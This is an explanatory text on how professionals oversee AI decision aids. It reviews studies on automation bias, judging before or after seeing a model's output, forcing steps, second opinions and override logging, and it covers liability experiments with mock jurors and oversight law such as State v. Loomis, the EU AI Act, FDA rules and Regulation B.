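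*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it matters if people make their own judgment before or after seeing an AI's, using 150 participants in Spain. They read testimony in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave ratings that fitted the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. About half the participants rated each case before seeing the AI's rating, then confirmed or changed their own. The others responded to the AI's rating first and then gave their own judgment.

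In the third case, 66 percent of the participants who judged first gave a rating that fitted the testimony, compared with 37 percent of those who had already seen the AI's wrong rating. But this advantage mostly disappeared once the first group saw the AI's rating too. Only 43 percent of their final ratings were right, not significantly more than the 34 percent among people who responded to the AI before giving their own view.

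Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's rating. Judging from the reported figures, another 67 chose "medium", a compromise between the one-sided testimony and the AI's wrong rating. In a second experiment, with 260 people and clearer testimony, the AI was wrong in three of nine cases. Among people who judged first, 31 percent made the right final decision in all three of those cases, compared with 30 percent of the others.

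Professionals may hold on to their first judgments more firmly. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start. The other eight recorded provisional findings first, and later changed only 5 percent of those that differed from the AI's.

On findings that experts usually agree about, the radiologists who judged first were right more often than the others when the AI was wrong (66 percent versus 62 percent) but less often when it was right (94 percent versus 96 percent). The AI was right on 94 percent of all findings, so the second difference, though smaller, applied to far more of them. These figures are imprecise because there were so few radiologists. Judging first did not take noticeably longer, but the radiologists who did it found the AI less useful.

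How firmly professionals hold to their own judgment also depends on working conditions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made a first assessment alone, then moved about halfway toward the AI's estimate on average. The AI influenced them more under time pressure.

In the largest recent trial with doctors, reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American physicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own reasoning with theirs. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent. Those who answered first scored 75 percent before seeing the AI and 82 percent after revising their answers. The 3-point advantage of seeing the AI first was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference much below 10 points.

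Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score that would matter most to a patient. But the AI alone averaged 87 percent, so anything that brought physicians closer to its answers would tend to raise their scores. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial provides little evidence about which order protects a physician from a wrong output.

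The order also affected the AI. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the researchers told the AI to ignore those answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of the cases where it had seen them, compared with 3 percent where it had not. A doctor who wants an independent opinion from a chatbot should therefore give it only the facts of the case. Otherwise its agreement may merely reflect her own view, and counting it as confirmation would be correlation neglect.

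Whether a professional should judge before or after seeing the model's output depends on the situation. Seeing the output first can improve decisions when the model is nearly always right and the professional has the same evidence as the model. Judging first makes more sense when she has to look for evidence herself, because she may stop looking if the model detects no problem. The experiments by Agudo and colleagues could not measure that benefit, since all the testimony was already on the screen. Judging first also leaves a record of the professional's unaided opinion.

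### Making people think before they accept

Making a judgment before seeing the model's answer is a form of cognitive forcing, which adds a step to a decision to interrupt quick, habitual thinking. Hospitals have long used checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 online participants. One group had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another had to click a button to see it, and a third had to wait 30 seconds for it.

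Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals. For comparison, some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and others worked without it.

| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
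| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| With a forcing step | 27% | 57% |

The forcing steps more than tripled accuracy on meals where the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than they would have without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed because, judging by the figures, accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 percent, which offset most of the gain. None of the three steps was significantly better than the others.

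A forcing step is more useful when the model is often wrong, or when accepting a wrong output does much more damage than rejecting a right one. At the same rates, if the AI had been wrong about only 5 percent of the meals, the steps would have lowered overall accuracy by almost 4 points.

Forcing steps also reduce goodwill. Participants found the system more complex with a forcing step, and people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An organization that picks the procedure its staff prefer may therefore end up with one that protects them poorly. The added time varies. A 30-second wait would add 50 minutes to a day with 100 outputs, and in the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who followed the instructions took about a minute and a half longer per case when they answered first.

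The forcing steps did not help everyone equally. Participants also had to choose the best replacement for the ingredient, which was harder. When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps raised the share who got both choices right from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy demanding thinking, with no significant gain among the others. Buçinca and colleagues studied online workers, so it is unclear how many doctors or judges would respond like either group.

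### Checking the inputs and getting another test

A professional who disagrees with an output should first check its inputs. This usually takes little effort, and it can end the dispute, because a wrong input gives everyone the same reason to discard the score. Glenn Rodríguez's parole board needed only to have someone correct question 19 and rerun the assessment.

If the inputs are right, the professional often cannot tell how far the model has already used her observation, but a further test can make that question unimportant. In the earlier example, a model gives a patient a 5 percent risk of illness and the doctor finds an alarming sign. The correct risk is 5, 14 or 30 percent, depending on how far the model used the sign. Suppose the doctor orders a test that is positive in 90 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of healthy ones, and whose result is independent of everything she and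 the model already know.

| How far the model used the sign | Risk before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| Partly | 14% | 59% | 1.7% |
| Not at all | 30% | 79% | 4.5% |

If she treats patients whose risk is above 20 percent, then in all three rows she would treat after a positive result and not after a negative one. The result settles whether to treat, even though she still does not know whether she or the model was closer to the truth. Repeating a test that the model has already used would help only by catching a faulty result.

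When there is no time for a test, or the test is itself risky, a doctor has to act on the best estimate and the harm each possible mistake could do. A parole board cannot test what a prisoner will do, but it can verify a job offer or ask for the record behind a disciplinary entry.

### Asking for a reason

Many systems require a written reason for an override. A useful reason includes what the professional observed, how she learned it, and whether the model had that information. A reviewer can quickly confirm "has taken this drug twice without a reaction" but can't check "clinical judgment".

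Such rules usually apply only to overrides. If accepting an output takes one click and rejecting it takes a paragraph, tired people will accept more outputs, including ones they doubt. In Catalonia, a second person must validate any change to a rating from RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Agudo and colleagues cite reports that officials disagree with the system only 3.2 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The validation rule may not be why officials disagree so rarely, and they may have good reasons to agree with most of the low ratings. But an organization could remove the imbalance by also requiring a reason for a random sample of acceptances, or whenever the final decision differs from the professional's own first judgment.

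### When to ask another person

In 2022 the philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement" for AI in diagnosis. A physician may proceed if the AI's diagnosis agrees with hers, but should get a second opinion from another physician if it conflicts. The rule uses colleagues' time only when there is a dispute, and it leaves a human responsible for the result. Agudo and colleagues similarly recommend that a person judge first, that the AI then check the judgment, and that an outside auditor or committee settle any discrepancy. Their experiments did not include such a third party.

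Having a second doctor settle disagreements between the first doctor and an AI can improve accuracy, depending on how independent the second doctor is. Suppose the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, each doctor is right in 800, and their errors are all independent. The first doctor and the AI agree in 740 cases and are right in 720 of them. If the second doctor settles the other 260, she gets 208 right, for a total of 928, compared with 900 for the AI alone.

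Now suppose the doctors find the same patients difficult, so the second doctor is right about only half of those the first gets wrong. She settles just 160 of the 260 disagreements correctly, and the total falls to 880. The hospital would have done better by always siding with the AI. Two doctors with the same training who look at the same scan may be closer to this situation, and telling the second what her colleague thinks makes them more likely to share errors. She should examine the case before hearing either opinion, and ideally have other evidence, such as from seeing the patient in person.

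Another objection is that the rule misses cases in which the doctor and the AI agree but are both wrong, as they are about 20 patients in the example with independent errors. There will be more of these cases if the doctor sees the AI's output first and adopts it. The rule therefore works best when she commits to a view before seeing the AI's. But in the study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who judged first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. If the choice is left to doctors, those who most need the rule may skip it, so the software or the hospital should request the second opinion automatically.

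Requiring a second opinion whenever someone overrides a model is impractical if the model raises many false alarms, as some sepsis systems have, because no hospital could call a second doctor for every dismissed alarm. A practical rule would require a second opinion only when a mistake would be serious and neither a quick check of the inputs nor a further test has settled the disagreement. Breast screening programs already use arbitration for some disputed mammograms, but most other fields would have to find the staff to do this.

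### Keeping score

To test professionals' exceptions as Meehl proposed, an organization needs more than a count of overrides.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The professional's judgment before seeing the output | Telling reliance apart from agreement |
| The output, the model's version and the input values | Finding input errors and changes in the model |
| The final decision and the reason for it | Testing which kinds of reason predict outcomes |
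| What later happened, and how anyone knows | Scoring the decision |

The log should include cases in which the professional followed the model, since otherwise it will omit every wrong output she accepted. Reviewers who judge what the right decision was should not know what the model or the professional recommended. When the decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome, as with selective labels in bail and lending, the organization may need random assignment or an independent review instead.

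Counting right and wrong overrides is a fair score only when false alarms and misses do equal harm. Suppose a doctor dismisses 100 alerts, and 60 of the patients were healthy while 40 were ill and went untreated. She was right 60% of the time, but if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, she prevented 60 units of harm and caused 360. The score has to use the same harm values for false alarms (F) and misses (M) as the threshold for acting.

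Individual scores are also very noisy. Someone who overrides a model at random in 20 evenly balanced cases will be right in 12 or more of them about a quarter of the time. Pooling overrides by the reason given will often be more informative. If doctors are nearly always right when they cite a dose the patient tolerated earlier, but right no more often than chance when they cite a general impression, a hospital can change its rules for both kinds of override without ranking its doctors.

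### Does feedback improve decisions?

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 74 studies comparing people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone. The combination tended to do better when people outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI outperformed them. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence did not reliably change these results.

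*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analyzed the same studies and found that most gave people little chance to learn. The typical study lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions that gave participants the right answer after each case.

The table shows how the combination performed relative to the better of the two alone, in standard deviations. A positive figure means that combining them helped.

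| | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies with AI explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Explanations may be more useful to people who can find out which ones accompany wrong answers, but the evidence is thin. The +0.30 estimate comes from only 24 comparisons, and its 95 percent interval runs from −0.18 to +0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback, so the studies that gave it may also have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

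In other cases, feedback was clearly not enough. The fact-checkers saw the correct answer after every statement and still trusted themselves too much, and the physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues learned each patient's outcome but kept believing the AI's meaningless labels. People who see only the results of their own choices may not see the comparison they need to correct their mistakes. A monthly summary could provide that comparison, for example by showing a doctor how patients fared when she overrode a particular kind of alert and when she followed it.

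Feedback in professional work is also slower and less certain than in an experiment. A radiologist may learn the truth about a scan only months later, if the patient returns to the same hospital.

### Loss of skill

All these procedures assume that the professional can still judge a case without the model. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* suggests that this ability may fade. It examined colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centers, before and after the centers introduced AI to help find growths. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent.

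This was an observational comparison of different patients in two periods, so the AI may not have caused the drop. The centers also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The study cannot show whether the doctors had lost a skill or had only grown used to help, in which case their performance might return to normal after a few weeks without it. It also provides no evidence about fields such as parole or lending, where it is harder to tell who was skilled to begin with.

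An organization can watch for a decline in its professionals' skill by recording their judgments before they see the model's output and checking whether accuracy falls over time on comparable cases. If it does, the organization could schedule regular work without the model before the professionals lose the ability to recognize when it is wrong.

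## What law and liability ask of the professional

Fear of blame can push professionals to follow a model whether or not it is right. Most of the legal rules protect their power to override it but give little guidance on when to do so.

### A recommendation as cover

In 2011, judges in Kentucky became more lenient after the state recommended how to use a risk score they already had. Before setting bail, a judge heard about the case by phone from a pretrial officer, who could mention whether the defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again was low, moderate or high. From June 8, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

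Albright used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. The state calculated the scores as before, so the recommendation added no new information. Still, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from a baseline of 31 percent, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation.

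The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they seem to have done in only about 80 percent of cases before. To account for this, Albright looked at cases near the cutoff between moderate and high risk. The recommendation itself raised the rate of lenient decisions there by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, an increase of 30 to 40 percent over the rate of about 16 percent just above the cutoff.

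Albright argues that the recommendation shielded judges from blame. People can see when a release goes badly but not when a detention was needless, a problem known as selective labels. A judge who followed the recommendation could blame the legislature if a release went badly.

The threshold formula shows how this could change a decision. Suppose a judge expects nine times as much blame for releasing someone who reoffends as for being needlessly strict. She will demand money bail when the risk is above 10 percent. If the recommendation halves the blame for a bad release, her threshold rises to about 18 percent. She will then release a defendant with a 15 percent risk without money bail, although she has learned nothing new about him.

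The results fit this explanation, but Albright did not measure blame directly. Judges may also have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. The study did not test whether their decisions became more accurate.

Protecting professionals when they follow a recommendation moves their decisions toward whatever cutoff the designers chose. In Kentucky, the lenient recommendation covered 90 percent of cases, while judges had previously been lenient in 32 percent. For the same reason, a strict recommendation could lead judges to detain people needlessly.

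### How jurors judge a doctor who overrides

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked roughly 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high. The doctor gave either the recommended dose or the other one, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating suggests less liability.

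*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so the researchers also surveyed German physicians.

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
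|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | High | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| High | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| High | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

Among the Americans surveyed in 2020, giving the dose the AI recommended raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whether or not it was the standard dose. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points. In the 2023 survey, these effects were 0.42 and 0.29 points. Attitudes may have changed, or the two samples may have differed in other ways.

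A doctor who wants to avoid blame should accept an AI's recommendation when it matches standard care. When the AI recommends something unusual, she has to depart from either its advice or standard care, and neither choice clearly protects her. This is evidence against some legal scholars' worry that malpractice law would make doctors reject unusual advice from an AI.

Avoiding blame is different from making the right decision, because jurors judge only treatments that went wrong. If a doctor overrides the model and prevents harm, there is no injury to sue over. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on both the chance of harm and the chance that jurors will hold her liable for it.

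Suppose an AI recommends a treatment that would harm 4 percent of similar patients, and the doctor's alternative would harm 3 percent. Suppose also that every harmed patient sues, and that jurors find against the doctor in 30 percent of cases if she followed the AI and 50 percent if she overrode it. Her chance of losing a lawsuit is then 1.2 percent if she follows the AI and 1.5 percent if she overrides it, even though overriding is safer for the patient. Overriding would lower her legal risk only if it reduced harm by more than 40 percent.

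### When the AI finds what a radiologist misses

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 mock jurors. In one of the experiment's two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
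|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and its all-clear results have a known error rate | 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

This pattern gives radiologists a reason to agree with the AI, especially when it flags something, because a false alarm is much less likely to end in a malpractice suit than a missed bleed. Suppose a radiologist thinks 1,000 flagged scans are clear and is right about 990. If she dismisses all the flags, ten patients could sue, and at these rates about seven would win. If she orders another test for everyone, she avoids those lawsuits, but 990 people get a test they did not need.

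The extra tests may be worth it for a brain bleed but do more harm than good for a less dangerous condition. A radiologist who fears being blamed for missing the less dangerous condition would still have a reason to order them.

Telling jurors the AI's error rate can make their judgments fairer. If a radiologist dismissed a flag, jurors need to know how often such flags are false. When only 19 percent of flagged patients have the condition, as with the sepsis alert described earlier, a dismissal that turns out to be wrong is not necessarily careless.

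How the radiologist reached a decision also matters to jurors. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later experiment in which 282 people judged a radiologist who wrongly dismissed an AI's flag. Nearly 75 percent thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, with the flag already visible, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag.

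The radiologist was equally wrong in both versions, so jurors were rewarding apparent care. This gives doctors a legal reason to record a judgment before seeing the AI's output, even though doing so improves accuracy less reliably. The experiment cannot show whether jurors cared that there was a second reading or that the first was done without the AI.

All these participants read short written accounts, without the competing expert testimony of a real trial. Most malpractice claims also settle before reaching a jury. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what jurors tend to blame doctors for than of how often doctors would lose. They also do not show how much fear of blame changes what doctors do.

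### Sentencing after *State v. Loomis*

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing. However, a judge may not use the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

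Sentencing reports that include a score must also carry written warnings that, among other things, the formula is secret, the scores are based on group data, and some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

The requirement for independent reasons discourages a judge from simply adopting the score, but nobody can easily check whether those reasons determined the sentence. Some of the bail judges Esthappan interviewed cited scores to justify decisions they had made on other grounds, and a sentencing judge could follow the score and cite other grounds. The warnings also have limited value because they do not help a judge tell whether a particular defendant's score is wrong.

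Eric Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret formula. The court answered, in part, that he could check the information about him that the formula used. Checking helps only if someone then corrects the errors, and nobody did that for Glenn Rodríguez in New York.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to supply each high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output and remain aware of this bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output in any particular situation.

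These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The date for AI in medical devices is August 2, 2028.

Article 14 mostly regulates the companies that make these systems. The organizations that use them have a separate duty, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This duty matters because a professional who can reject an output may still have no time to examine the case, or a manager who discourages her from rejecting it.

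Awareness of automation bias is the weakest part of these rules. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who had received AI training still scored lower when given flawed recommendations. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Article 14 also doesn't mention the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, so an overseer could satisfy it by rejecting good advice.

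Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the organization what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right covers most stand-alone high-risk systems when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful.

It is less clear when this right takes effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed, so the right may have little practical use before December 2027.

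### American rules on medical software and lending

In 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes, is that the software does not analyze medical images. Another is that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them. Opaque software will often fail this condition.

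Under its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), the FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Much of the agency's earlier policy remains, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. The FDA does not review the accuracy of exempt software before sale, so the doctor's own check matters more.

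Lenders have a more specific duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the main specific reasons or tell him that he can request them. The reasons must describe what actually led to the refusal, and saying that he failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. If he passed the model's test but a loan officer turned him down because of something she learned, the stated reason must come from her assessment.

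The duty therefore discourages an officer from refusing someone on a vague impression. It does much less to prevent unjustified approvals, such as when an officer favors borrowers from their home province, because approved borrowers do not receive a list of reasons.

On April 17, 2026, bank regulators also replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The old guidance had advised banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden decisions turned out. It treated frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model might need revision. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists a 1997 document on credit-scoring models among the other documents that regulators rescinded.

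The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) takes a risk-based approach and is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not apply to generative or agentic AI, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes. A bank can track its overrides as before.

### Can people do what oversight rules ask?

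In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. The policies can then make a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to adopt, while shifting responsibility from the agency and the vendor to frontline staff. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would review the proposal before the agency could go ahead.

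European data protection specialists have raised similar concerns. TechDispatch (2025) rejects several assumptions about oversight, including that automation does not influence human judgment and that operators have the authority to decide.

Much of the evidence supports Green. For example, most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the score when they used their discretion. But the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County resisted faulty scores fairly well, and loan evaluators improved on an algorithm when they had an explanation of its output and a detailed file. People can sometimes oversee a model, so an agency should test whether its own staff can under their working conditions.

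A reply to Green is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. It gives people someone who can hear their objections, and it makes someone answerable for the result. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), from the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge wrong or unfair decisions without knowing why those decisions were made. Rodríguez won parole with the same high score because the commissioners could listen to him and decide differently. He would have stayed in prison if the score alone had determined the outcome.

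This is a good argument for letting people appeal, but it does not require a person to approve every output. An appeal needs a reviewer who can see the inputs, investigate the objection and change the result. An employee who approves hundreds of outputs a day may be unable to do any of this.

The argument from accountability is weaker if the professional could not realistically have recognized the error. Suppose a hospital gives a doctor an opaque score without a list of its inputs and allows her one minute per patient. Blaming her for accepting a wrong score would hide the hospital's responsibility for the conditions it set. Green's proposal would make the institution answer for those conditions before it adopts the model, and patients could still appeal to someone afterward.
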